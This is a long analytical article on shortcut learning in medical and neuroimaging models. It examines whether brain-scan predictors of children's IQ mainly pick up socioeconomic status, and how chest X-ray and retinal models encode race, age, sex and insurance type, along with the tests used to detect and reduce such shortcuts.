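| Cortical thickness, no adjustment | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Cortical thickness, the other variable subtracted | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The drop from 0.36 to 0.23 means that connectivity explained 13% of the variance in IQ before the adjustment and 5% after it. With a second method, which adds up the connections that correlate with the score, the correlation halved from 0.26 to 0.13, a proportionally larger drop. These second figures come from the preprint of the study, which Marek, Donohue and colleagues posted in December 2025.

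The adjustment has two weaknesses, which bias the result in opposite directions. The researchers subtracted SES only from the test data, because subtracting it from both the training and test data can inflate or deflate the result. The model therefore trained on unadjusted scans and fitted some of its weights to SES. A model trained on the part of IQ that is unrelated to SES might do better than 0.23. However, the researchers subtracted only one neighbourhood index, so some of the remaining 0.23 may come from family circumstances that the index misses.

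The third row of the table comes from confound-isolating cross-validation, which Chyzhyk and colleagues describe. Like matched evaluation, this method changes the test sample instead of subtracting the confound. Large random samples of these children always show a correlation between IQ and SES, so the team drew 1,000 test samples of 50 children, small enough for the correlation to vanish in some of them by chance. It trained each model on the other 4,529 children. A model that had learned only the neighbourhood index should fail when IQ and the index are unrelated. The correlation between predicted and actual IQ was 0.24, almost the same as after the subtraction, so the surviving signal is probably not an artefact of the regression.

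### Training only on children from wealthy neighbourhoods

A model can learn a shortcut only if the shortcut works in its training data. The researchers therefore trained models on children from high-SES neighbourhoods, where SES varies little and hardly correlates with IQ, and tested them on children from all neighbourhoods. They also trained models on children from low-SES neighbourhoods and tested them the same way.

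For these tests, the researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of brain measurements and the weighted sum of scores on separate cognitive tests that correlate most strongly. Each training group had 579 children (569 in the preprint). The researchers matched the groups' IQ distributions so that the high-SES group would not have a narrower range of scores.

| Training group | Correlation with IQ, Science | Correlation with IQ, preprint |
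|---|---|---|
| All neighbourhoods | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| High SES only | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Low SES only | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The model trained on high-SES children did not predict IQ in the wider population. Training on a group of the same size from all neighbourhoods gave 0.30, so a lack of data does not explain the failure. The Philadelphia study, which split its sample by race, had no such control for sample size.

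The team then widened the training group in 54 steps, from high-SES children alone to the full SES range, and trained 100 models at each step. The correlation between SES and IQ in the training data rose from 0.08 to 0.31, and the average correlation between the models' predictions and IQ in the test sample rose from 0.03 to 0.23. When the researchers tested the models on 877 adults from the Human Connectome Project, the average correlation also rose, from 0.03 to about 0.20.

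This result is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.23 that remained after the adjustment. If that correlation reflected a link between brain and IQ that had nothing to do with circumstances and was equally strong in every neighbourhood, high-SES children should be enough to learn it. Across the full range of neighbourhoods, cutting the training sample from 2,316 to 579 lowered the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.30. The same proportional loss would reduce 0.23 to about 0.20, well above the 0.01 observed.

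Circumstances that the neighbourhood index misses could explain both findings. Subtracting the index would not remove their influence, but they probably vary less among children in wealthy neighbourhoods, so a model would have little to learn from there. Alternatively, the link between brain and IQ may really be weaker among these children.

#### Controls

Any restriction on the training sample might make a model worse. To check this, the researchers trained models on children with few emotional and behavioural problems, then gradually added children with more. Adding them made no difference to predictions of IQ or SES. The IQ models also worked across the sexes, with a correlation of 0.31 when trained on girls and tested on boys, and 0.29 the other way round.

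SES models were much less sensitive to restrictions on IQ. When trained only on children with IQ scores above 110, their predictions still had a correlation with SES above 0.20. In training samples where IQ and SES were almost unrelated, SES models reached a correlation of 0.19 and IQ models only 0.01.

Narrowing the training sample by family income or parental education also weakened the IQ models, but less than narrowing it by neighbourhood did, even though income and education correlate slightly more strongly with IQ than neighbourhood does. Marek and colleagues infer that neighbourhoods matter especially. Another explanation is that the neighbourhood index is a proxy for more things than income or education is. The study's 21 sites are in different parts of the country and use different scanners, so choosing children from wealthy neighbourhoods also changes the mix of sites, and probably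 of races. The researchers corrected for scanner differences when they ranked the 649 variables, and the ranking hardly changed, but this does not rule out scanner effects in the restricted models.

The ancestry check has a similar gap. The team narrowed the training sample along each of 32 genetic components in turn, and on average its SES models predicted about as well as before. That average could hide an effect of the first few components, which usually capture most of the ancestry differences in a sample. The SES map also looked similar in 32,572 adults from the UK Biobank, 95% of them White. These results are reasonable grounds for thinking that race does not account for the link between SES and the brain. But both checks concern SES, so they do not rule out that the IQ models also used race, as the models of school achievement in the Philadelphia cohort apparently did.

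### Testing an IQ model on SES

The most direct test for a shortcut is to compare a model's predictions with the suspected confounder instead of the target. The researchers trained 500 ridge regressions to predict IQ, each on 500 children, and then correlated the predictions with both IQ and SES in the replication sample. The predictions correlated more strongly with SES than with IQ, even though these models were given no information about SES. Predictions from models trained on SES also correlated more strongly with SES than with IQ.

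So the IQ models not only encode SES but use it to predict IQ. Marek and colleagues conclude that the models learn SES, the shortcut, better than IQ, the intended target.

A model's predictions could correlate more strongly with SES than with cognitive test scores even if the model had learned a real signal of ability as well as the shortcut. First, SES has a stronger trace in the scans. Second, a child can have a bad day on a cognitive test, which lowers the correlation between any prediction and the score, while the neighbourhood index does not vary in this way.

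### Can SES account for all of the prediction?

The following calculation, which does not appear in the paper, uses the product rule from "How a model can score well by recognising a group" as a check.

A model that predicted IQ only through the neighbourhood index could not correlate with IQ at more than 0.31, the index's own correlation with IQ. The connectivity model reached 0.36, which is a small margin, particularly since the paper elsewhere gives 0.32 for an unadjusted IQ model.

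But 0.31 is a ceiling for a model that detects SES perfectly, and no model did. The best SES models correlated with the index at 0.40, so a model that predicted IQ only by detecting the index should reach about

0.40 × 0.31 = 0.12

The actual correlation was roughly three times as high. The rule assumes that average IQ, or the average prediction, changes linearly with SES, but a moderately curved relationship is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The IQ models must use something besides what the SES index measures.

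That could still be SES in a broader sense. Suppose the index is a noisy measure of a child's overall circumstances, and these circumstances are the only reason the scans predict IQ. If the index correlates with overall circumstances at q, each correlation in the product is q times its true value, so the expected result becomes 0.12 / q². This equals 0.36 when q is about 0.59. Overall circumstances would then correlate with IQ at 0.31 / 0.59 = 0.53, and with the model's predictions at 0.40 / 0.59 = 0.68.

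Those figures are hard to reach. Family income and parental education each correlate with IQ at only 0.34. Combining them with neighbourhood, school quality and everything else that differs between families would give a stronger correlation. A broader measure of SES would therefore narrow the gap, and the ABCD Study contains much of the data needed to test whether it would close it completely.

Marek was less cautious in WashU Medicine's press release, *Socioeconomic factors linked to lasting imprint in kids' brains*, where he said he concluded from the results that "IQ is not rooted in neurobiology". But after adjustment for SES, connectivity still correlated with IQ at 0.23 and cortical thickness at 0.13. According to the release, IQ also had no correlation with brain structure or function among high-SES children. The 0.01 does not show this, because it comes from a model that was trained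 on high-SES children but tested on children from every background. Nico Dosenbach, the study's senior author, made a weaker claim. He told Hamilton (2026), in *Socioeconomic factors are becoming 'biologically embedded' in children's brains*, that SES was by far the dominant variable, but Hamilton also reports that he accepted a small link between brain development and both IQ and mental health.

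Even the cautious interpretation has serious consequences for earlier research. Theodore Satterthwaite, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania who co-wrote a commentary on the study in Science, told Hamilton that some studies linking cognitive performance to the brain "may require re-evaluation". Taking SES into account could weaken or cancel their findings.

### Why training on poorer children still works

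Models trained only on low-SES children did as well as those trained on the full range. If the models depend on variation in SES, the low-SES group might have been expected to fail too, since it also covers only part of the range. Marek and colleagues describe the result as a sign that the link between brain and IQ depends nonlinearly on SES, but this mostly restates the finding rather than explaining it.

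One explanation is that the shortcut still works within the low-SES group. Poor neighbourhoods may differ from one another more than wealthy ones do. The cut-offs are weak evidence of this, since the low-SES group begins 0.79 points below the median index score and the high-SES group only 0.50 points above it. If SES and IQ remain clearly correlated among the poorer children, a model can learn the same shortcut from them. This explanation fails if the correlation is as low as the 0.08 found among the high-SES children.

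A second explanation is that the model picks up the effects of hardship itself. Some children in poor neighbourhoods sleep badly or live with constant stress, while others do not. If these hardships both alter connectivity and lower test scores, a model could learn the link among poorer children even when their neighbourhood scores are identical. Fewer children in wealthy neighbourhoods face these hardships, so a model would see few examples there.

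It is also possible that brain differences matter more for test performance among poorer children for some other reason. Marek and colleagues compare their finding to the Scarr–Rowe effect, the hypothesis that IQ is more heritable among high-SES children. The comparison is awkward because, under that hypothesis, we would expect high-SES children to be the better training group if the scans mainly picked up inherited differences in ability.

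### Confounder, inherited traits or cause

Socioeconomic status (SES) can correlate with both the brain and IQ for several reasons, and what the drop from 0.36 to 0.23 means depends on which of them apply.

The researchers interpret SES as a confounder. In their view, a child's surroundings alter the brain's sensory and motor networks and separately affect test scores through schooling and other opportunities. If so, the brain differences play no role in the scores, and subtracting SES removes a false association.

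SES may also reflect parents' traits. Parents who do well on cognitive tests tend to get more education, earn more and live in better neighbourhoods, and their children inherit some of the genes involved. Lee and Morris (2025), in a review of genetic research on intelligence, cite a study that compared children's genetic scores with those of their parents. Chance determines which genes a child receives from each parent, so differences from the parents' scores work like a randomised experiment. These random differences had about 80% of the effect on IQ that the genetic score appeared to have without this control. If some of the same genes affect connectivity, subtracting SES removes part of a real biological link between brain and IQ. The ancestry checks do not address this possibility, because families of the same ancestry also differ genetically.

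Finally, SES may act on test scores through the brain. Poverty could disturb sleep and raise stress, which could change how the brain works and make a child do worse on the test. Connectivity would then mediate the effect of SES on IQ. The scan would contain real information about why a child scored low, but adjusting for SES would remove much of it. In the press release, Dosenbach said the scans show "a tired and stressed brain", not a less intelligent one. If fatigue also lowers the child's score, the model has detected something relevant to IQ, though not something fixed or innate.

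The evidence for sleep and stress comes from comparing brain maps. The researchers extracted the pattern that the maps for all 649 variables had most in common, which was almost identical to the SES map. This shared pattern correlated at 0.49 with the effects of a stimulant drug, at 0.34 with the density of receptors for norepinephrine, a chemical involved in alertness, and at 0.44 with a map of sleep derived from brain-wave recordings. The map for a combined measure of abuse, neglect and household difficulties correlated with the SES map at 0.50. Similar maps do not establish a common cause, and the sleep correlation was much higher, at 0.95, in the preprint by Marek and colleagues.

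Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University who was not involved in the study, asked whether the scans show a passing state or a lasting effect on development. He told Mesa that SES correlates more strongly with connectivity, which changes over time, than with cortical thickness, which is more stable. Poldrack once scanned his own brain hundreds of times over a year and found that the largest changes were in sensory and motor regions and depended on whether he had consumed caffeine. A poor night's sleep before the scan could therefore produce some of the SES pattern. However, SES models based on cortical thickness did almost as well as those based on connectivity (0.38 against 0.39), a result that is hard to attribute to one night of poor sleep.

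Marek told Hamilton that the study does not prove that sleep, stress or screen time cause the brain differences. Lucinda Sisk and Satterthwaite go further in their commentary, arguing that the results show a need for public policies that help families early on, Scientific American reports. There are good reasons to support poor families whatever brain scans show, but the scans add to the case only if poverty causes the differences. Researchers could test part of this by running trials that improve children's sleep and scanning their brains before and after.

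### Comparing siblings

Siblings who grow up together share their parents, neighbourhood and most of their family's circumstances. If the sibling with the larger brain also tends to have the higher IQ, differences in SES between families cannot explain the association. Comparing siblings is a stratified analysis in which each family is its own group.

*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison in two datasets. In 1,022 people from the Human Connectome Project, brain volume correlated with intelligence at 0.18 within families. In 2,698 people from a Minnesota family study, head circumference correlated with intelligence at 0.19. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, which raises them. Earlier sibling studies had found no link, but each had fewer than 100 participants, too few to detect a correlation this small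 reliably.

Brain volume correlates with IQ at about 0.25 in the general population, according to Lee and Morris. Most of that association seems to persist within families, where the correlation is 0.18, although the correction for measurement error makes the two figures hard to compare exactly. The within-family correlation is still weak. It explains about 3% of the variance, and many people with smaller brains than their siblings outscore them.

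Siblings can also differ in ways that affect both brain size and IQ, such as birth weight or childhood illness, so Lee and colleagues also looked at genetic data. Variants associated with a larger brain tended to be associated with more years of education, but many variants associated with education had no link to brain size. We would expect this asymmetry if brain size is one of several things that affect cognitive ability. In a later study that Lee and Morris describe, the 24 variants most strongly linked to brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of 243 variants linked to IQ affected brain volume in the same direction. The pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants for brain size. Lee and Morris suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

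The sibling results contradict the broad claim that IQ has no basis in the brain. They do not support the models that Marek and colleagues tested, which used connectivity and cortical thickness instead of total volume. The same comparison could be made for those models within the ABCD Study, whose participants include siblings and twins. SES differences between families cannot explain a model's success at predicting which of two siblings has the higher score. A model that fails at this has probably learned about families and their circumstances.

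## Disease predicted from chest X-rays and retinal photographs

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray with few errors, although radiologists cannot. Networks trained to detect disease use the same images, so they could use race, age, sex or wealth as a shortcut. However, race predicts most chest diseases only weakly, and far less well than a good model does. A demographic shortcut could account for much of a model's accuracy in the brain-scan studies, but the main concern about race in chest X-rays is that a model that does detect disease may still make different errors for different groups.

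### Recognising race in scans

In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The Lancet Digital Health published the study in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author, and later papers usually cite it under her name. The chest X-rays came from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), Stanford (CheXpert) and Emory University Hospital. The researchers tested each network on held-out patients and on X-rays from the other two hospitals. For other kinds of scan, the networks only had to distinguish Black from White patients.

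| Scan | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.84 or 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 | not tested |

(The preprint gives two different values for mammograms and for hand X-rays.)

The team then tested possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and patients' diagnoses with 0.61 at most. The networks still reached 0.93 to 0.94 on X-rays that showed no disease. When the team dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.94 or higher. The networks did about equally well for men and women and for all age groups.

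Information about race was spread across the image. When the researchers divided X-rays into nine squares and blanked out any one of them, the AUC for predicting race stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only a single square from the top row, it was 0.87. Networks also recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

These tests mostly examined one possible explanation at a time, and Banerjee and colleagues accept that a combination of features might explain the result. Dimming bright pixels also leaves the shape of the bones visible. The team thought differences in how technicians took the images did not sufficiently explain the result, partly because the Boston and Stanford patients had their X-rays in the same places whatever their race. But patients at one hospital can still have different kinds of X-ray. *The Impact of Preprocessing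 Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites later research which found that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, contribute substantially to race recognition. It also cites a study in which a model recognised race from the distribution of grey levels alone, with no information about anatomy.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with board-certified radiologists and found that the model's features contained significantly more information about race than the radiologists could extract from the images. A radiologist checking a model's output would therefore be unlikely to notice that race had influenced it.

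### Recognising health insurance in normal X-rays

X-rays also carry some information about socioeconomic status. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) reported an AUC of 0.70 for identifying Boston patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. But the network focused on joints and the edges of bones, which suggested it was detecting age. Age is a confounder because nearly all Americans qualify for Medicare, another public programme, at 65.

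In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) removed much of this confounding by keeping only patients under 65 whose X-rays showed no disease and no medical devices. This left 36,255 images from Boston and 6,261 from Stanford. They trained three types of network to distinguish public from private insurance. The best reached an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford, and the others scored between 0.61 and 0.67. When the researchers assigned the insurance labels at random, the AUC fell to about 0.50.

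Race could have been the shortcut, since 44% of White patients in the Boston training data had private insurance, compared with 27% of Black patients. However, a network trained only on White patients still reached 0.695 in Boston and 0.65 at Stanford. Models that received age, sex and race instead of an image reached 0.59 at most. That figure may slightly understate how much a network could gain from demographics, because the researchers sorted ages into three broad bands and a network may be able to estimate age more finely from an X-ray.

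Chen and colleagues suggest that poverty, stress and poor nutrition may leave physical traces, and that equipment or care pathways may also differ between patients. They lean towards physical traces because the result was strongest in data from a single hospital. But even a single hospital has several X-ray machines and takes some X-rays at the bedside of patients too ill to stand. The public insurance group also combines Medicaid with Medicare. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through disability or serious illness, so some of the signal may reflect poor health that the "no finding" label does not capture. Repeating the analysis with Medicaid patients alone would help separate poverty from disability.

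### Why encoding does not show use

A model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from the model's features, and uses the attribute if the model's predictions depend on it. Banerjee and colleagues tested for encoding in a network trained to detect disease. They froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race from the frozen layers' features. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that disease models are likely to learn racial cues "and incorporate these cues in their decision making."

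The second half of that conclusion does not follow. Suppose a network that sorts objects by colour has one feature for redness and another for roundness. A new last layer could identify the round objects perfectly, even if the original last layer gave roundness no weight.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* how little the test reveals by applying it to networks that could not have learned a racial shortcut for disease. The table gives the AUCs for recognising race in the Stanford X-rays.

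| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network trained on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from a network never trained on X-rays predicted race as accurately as the disease network's features did. So the test mainly shows that X-rays contain information about race and that general-purpose image features preserve it.

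To test whether the disease network used race to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues examined the direction in which its features varied most, which separated patients with and without disease. If the network used race, racial groups should have differed along this direction. The researchers saw no obvious pattern, and nearly all pairwise differences between race and sex groups were statistically insignificant. They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It recognised race much better than the disease network did, by about 0.17 in AUC, but did not detect disease any better.

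Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much a racial shortcut could contribute. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appeared in 41% of the White, 42% of the Asian and 33% of the Black patients at Stanford. A model that recognised race perfectly and nothing else would detect effusion with an AUC of about 0.51 there, and about 0.55 in Boston, where the racial difference was larger. The actual networks reached 0.87 and 0.90. Race can therefore explain very little of their accuracy, so ordinary training should do little to make them rely on it.

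A small effect on accuracy can still matter to patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers wrongly labelled patients from under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients. Glocker and colleagues saw the same pattern when they set their network to label 20% of all sick patients healthy. The rate for Black patients was 23% at Stanford and 25% in Boston. The groups also differed in age and disease prevalence. After the researchers resampled the test data to balance race, age and prevalence, the rates for all groups came close to 20%.

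For effusion, even after resampling, the networks flagged Black patients less often, whether or not they had it, and at Stanford they were also worse at telling which Black patients had it. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links. Errors in the disease labels might also explain these differences, and resampling would not correct those errors.

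Sutariya and Petersen conclude from this work that racial shortcut learning in single-disease models is minor, "if at all". Their own disease network, trained on one front-view X-ray per patient, encoded race only weakly, with an AUC of 0.64. Cropping X-rays to the area around the lungs reduced race recognition on the Stanford images from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. They recommend cropping to reduce racial shortcut learning, but race recognition measures how well the network encodes race, not whether it uses race to diagnose disease. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups is a more relevant measure, and cropping had mixed effects on it, reducing it from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but raising it slightly in Boston, from 0.033 to 0.035.

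These findings may not extend to foundation models, which developers train on large image collections and then adapt to many tasks. Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined one for chest X-rays in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023). According to Sutariya and Petersen, its features differed more by race than those of a single-disease model.

### Shortcut testing

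The method that Brown and colleagues applied to the acne classifier, which they call shortcut testing or ShorT, is a more direct test of use. It has five steps:

1. Give a network two output layers that share the same features. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the attribute, such as age.
2. Train many copies, each with a different weight on the attribute task. A positive weight pushes the shared features to encode the attribute more strongly, and a negative weight pushes them to discard it.
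3. Freeze each copy's features and train a new layer to predict the attribute. Its accuracy measures how strongly the copy encodes the attribute.
4. Measure unfairness, meaning how much the disease predictions' true and false positive rates vary with the attribute.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between encoding and unfairness across the copies. This is a correlation between ranks, so it does not assume a straight-line relationship.

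The researchers first tried the method on effusion and age in a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where patients with effusion were on average three years older than the others. Copies of the model that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair (a correlation of 0.22). The researchers then strengthened the shortcut by dropping some patients to widen the age gap to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they removed the shortcut by balancing the ages, the correlation was no longer significant.

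This experiment also confirmed that how well a model encodes age is a poor guide to how much it relies on age. Among copies that encoded age about equally well, predicting it to within about nine years, performance varied by about 2% per decade of patients' age in those trained on the balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the data with the widened gap.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether networks used race to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in Black and White patients at Stanford. Across 123 copies of the network, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (Spearman correlation 0.469). Some copies were fairer than the original network and just as accurate, so a hospital would not have to give up accuracy to avoid the shortcut.

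The correlation of 0.469 shows that a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its size. The 123 copies also share the same training and test patients, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. A larger problem is that the method deliberately produces networks that encode race more or less strongly than ordinary training would. The correlation therefore shows that encoding race can make this kind of network less fair, but not how much an ordinary network uses race.

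That may be why the result seems to conflict with that of Glocker and colleagues, who examined networks after training without deliberately varying what the networks encoded. They also studied effusion and the "no finding" label instead of cardiomegaly. A network could use race to predict one disease but not another, so both results may be correct.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes another test, which does not require retraining the suspect model. The test ranks the regions of an image by their importance to three models: the suspect model, a model that predicts sex, and a disease model trained on balanced data. The suspect model may be using sex if its ranking resembles the sex model's more closely than the balanced model's ranking does. The evidence is correlational, and two models can rely on the same region for different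 reasons.

### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

Like the brain-scan models, a disease model with a group shortcut can rank patients well within every group and still give one group scores that are too high. This error does not show up in the AUC within each group. Hospitals usually flag everyone above a single threshold, so more people in that group will be flagged, whether or not they are ill.

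Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models that covered 13 findings. When they combined the hospitals, the AUC differed significantly between racial groups in 40 models. Within Boston or Stanford alone, it did not differ significantly in any model. False positive rates still differed significantly in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. For every 100 X-rays without the finding, the typical Boston model produced 12 more false positives in the racial group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford the difference was six.

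The combined analysis was misleading because the hospitals treated different populations. All of the Hispanic test patients with a recorded race came from Boston, and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals. Age also confounded the comparison between insurance groups. Medicare patients were much older than the rest, and the differences in AUC were no longer significant once the researchers compared patients of similar age at the same hospital.

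The remaining differences in false positives are consistent with a racial shortcut, but anything else that makes one group's X-rays look more diseased on average would have the same effect. Comparing patients with the same hospital, age band and X-ray view reduced the number of models with a significant racial difference, but 88 still had one. The pattern also appeared in models built on an untrained network and in models pretrained on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, so unbalanced pretraining is an unlikely cause.

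The models may rank patients less accurately in some groups even though the differences in AUC were not significant. Within one hospital, the test would typically have missed differences smaller than about 0.07 or 0.08, so a real disadvantage like the one Glocker and colleagues found for Black patients with effusion at Stanford could have gone undetected.

### Corrections that fail at other hospitals

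If a model uses a demographic shortcut, developers can try to remove it through training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, using ordinary training and five methods intended to remove shortcuts or make models more robust. Some of these methods give more weight to under-represented groups, and others penalise features that reveal the group.

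Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates. The correlation was 0.82 for age when models predicted "no finding" and 0.71 for race when they predicted effusion. This resembles the ShorT result, but models can also differ in other ways, so the correlations alone do not prove that the encoding caused the gaps.

The corrections worked well on new patients from the same hospital. Ordinary models for cardiomegaly missed the disease at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrections closed this gap with little loss of AUC. For "no finding", however, models with more equal error rates tended to be less equally calibrated across groups, meaning that a predicted risk of 30% was further from the true frequency in some groups than in others.

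The improvements often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of disease and attribute. For effusion and age, the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. But in five combinations the correlation was negative, so the fairest model in Boston would tend to be less fair at other hospitals. In three more it was positive but weak. Accuracy carried over much more reliably than fairness.

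The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) describes a model trained at Stanford that wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points that a hospital relying on the developer's fairness report would not have known about.

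Yang and colleagues found that the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. This gives developers a reason to reduce encoding, even though a model may encode an attribute without using it. Removing the attribute from the model's features ensures that the model cannot use it, however the attribute relates to disease at the next hospital.

Reducing shortcut learning is still an open problem. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several methods on three datasets, including one in which sex was a shortcut for effusion. They got the best results by repeating under-represented combinations of sex and disease in the training data and also training the model to store information about disease and sex in separate sets of features.

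### Erasing age and sex from a model's features

A model's dependence on some attributes may be legitimate. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing information about age makes a glaucoma model less accurate, the model may have been using a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased. Alternatively, glaucoma may alter the eye in some of the same ways as ageing, so removing age also removes real signs of disease. Sharma calls this second possibility an overlap.

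Sharma's test starts with concept erasure. A network describes each image by a list of numbers, which places the image at a point in a space with many dimensions. To find the age direction, Sharma subtracts the average position of images from people under 60 from the average position for people aged 60 or over. The sex direction comes from the same calculation for men and women. After scaling both directions to length one and making them perpendicular, erasure removes each image's component along them:

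x_erased = x − (x · d_age) d_age − (x · d_sex) d_sex

Here x is the image's list of features, and d_age and d_sex are the two directions. Sharma then trains a simple disease classifier on the features before and after erasure, and uses the drop in AUC to measure how much erasure worsens disease prediction.

The test covered six foundation models and three datasets. Two datasets contained retinal photographs labeled for glaucoma, and the third contained NIH chest X-rays labeled for cardiomegaly and effusion. Erasing age and sex reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest losses, of up to 0.09, were on PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. Losses were about 0.02 or less on ODIR-5K, the other retinal dataset, and between 0.01 and 0.03 on the chest X-rays.

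### Repeating the erasure on matched patients

To distinguish a shortcut from an overlap between demographic and disease features, Sharma repeated the erasure on pairs of patients, one diseased and one healthy, who were of the same sex and no more than two years apart in age. A classifier trained on such pairs can't learn to use age or sex as a shortcut. If erasure still reduces its accuracy, the erased directions must contain signs of the disease itself.

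Removing any two directions can lower accuracy, so the test needs a control. Sharma randomly reassigned the patients' ages and sexes, calculated new directions from the shuffled values and erased those instead. The test measures the change in AUC beyond this control, averaged over 20 ways of pairing the patients. A negative value would indicate an overlap.

On PAPILA, Sharma had only the 79 age-matched pairs mentioned earlier, too few to match on sex as well.

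| Model | Change in AUC, all PAPILA eyes | Change, age-matched eyes | Change beyond the control, age-matched eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | −0.057 | +0.010 | +0.017 |
| DINOv2 | −0.090 | −0.003 | +0.003 |
| Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.012 | +0.010 |

Erasure no longer reduced performance in any of the three models, which suggests an age shortcut. The classifiers trained on matched eyes still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80, so the images also contain real signs of glaucoma.

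Results from the healthy eyes support this interpretation. The ten with the highest glaucoma scores from RETFound belonged to people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest scores. But an ophthalmologist who did not know the ages or scores found no clear difference between the two groups in the shape of the optic disc, a standard sign of glaucoma.

In the other datasets, matching on age alone left a small drop in performance for cardiomegaly in all three chest X-ray models and for glaucoma in one of the ODIR-5K models. Sharma would have classified these cases as overlaps based on age matching alone. After matching on sex too, Sharma found that the remaining drop was 0.001 or less, which suggests that the classifiers had been using sex as a shortcut.

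Fine-tuning, or adjusting a foundation model to a particular task, can strengthen a shortcut without visibly changing accuracy. On PAPILA, fine-tuning RETFound left the AUC at about 0.83, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the much larger ODIR-5K dataset, where age and glaucoma were only weakly linked, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation with age only from 0.11 to 0.15.

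### How small an overlap could the test detect?

A finding of no overlap is informative only if the test can detect overlap, so Sharma planted signals with known answers in the data. The first check selected younger healthy people from ODIR-5K to worsen the confounding, widening the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, the drop in performance from erasure nearly doubled in the whole sample, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess drop after age matching hardly changed because matching had removed the added confounding, as it should.

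For the second check, Sharma created an artificial overlap by shifting the features of diseased patients along the age direction, which made them look older to the classifier whatever their age. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the excess performance loss in matched patients was 0.024 for cardiomegaly but only 0.007 for glaucoma. The glaucoma loss was small because the classifier recovered much of the erased signal from other features that correlated with it. The same shift had produced a loss of 0.125 in the whole sample, so the test can understate a substantial overlap.

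The test can also raise false alarms. In three of six trials with DINOv2, a planted age shortcut that involved no overlap produced an excess cost of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the test's resolution limit. After matching on age and sex, no excess cost in the real data was above 0.005, and Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every case. A weak overlap could still exist alongside the shortcut, particularly in glaucoma, where there is a strong biological reason to expect one.

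The limit of 0.005 is probably too low for PAPILA, since Sharma measured it on the much larger ODIR-5K. With no overlap, the change beyond the control should be about zero, but for RETFound on PAPILA it was +0.017, which suggests that chance differences there can be several times larger than 0.005. DINOv2's loss of 0.09 is still much larger than noise of that size, so the evidence for an age shortcut on PAPILA is much stronger than the evidence against a small overlap.

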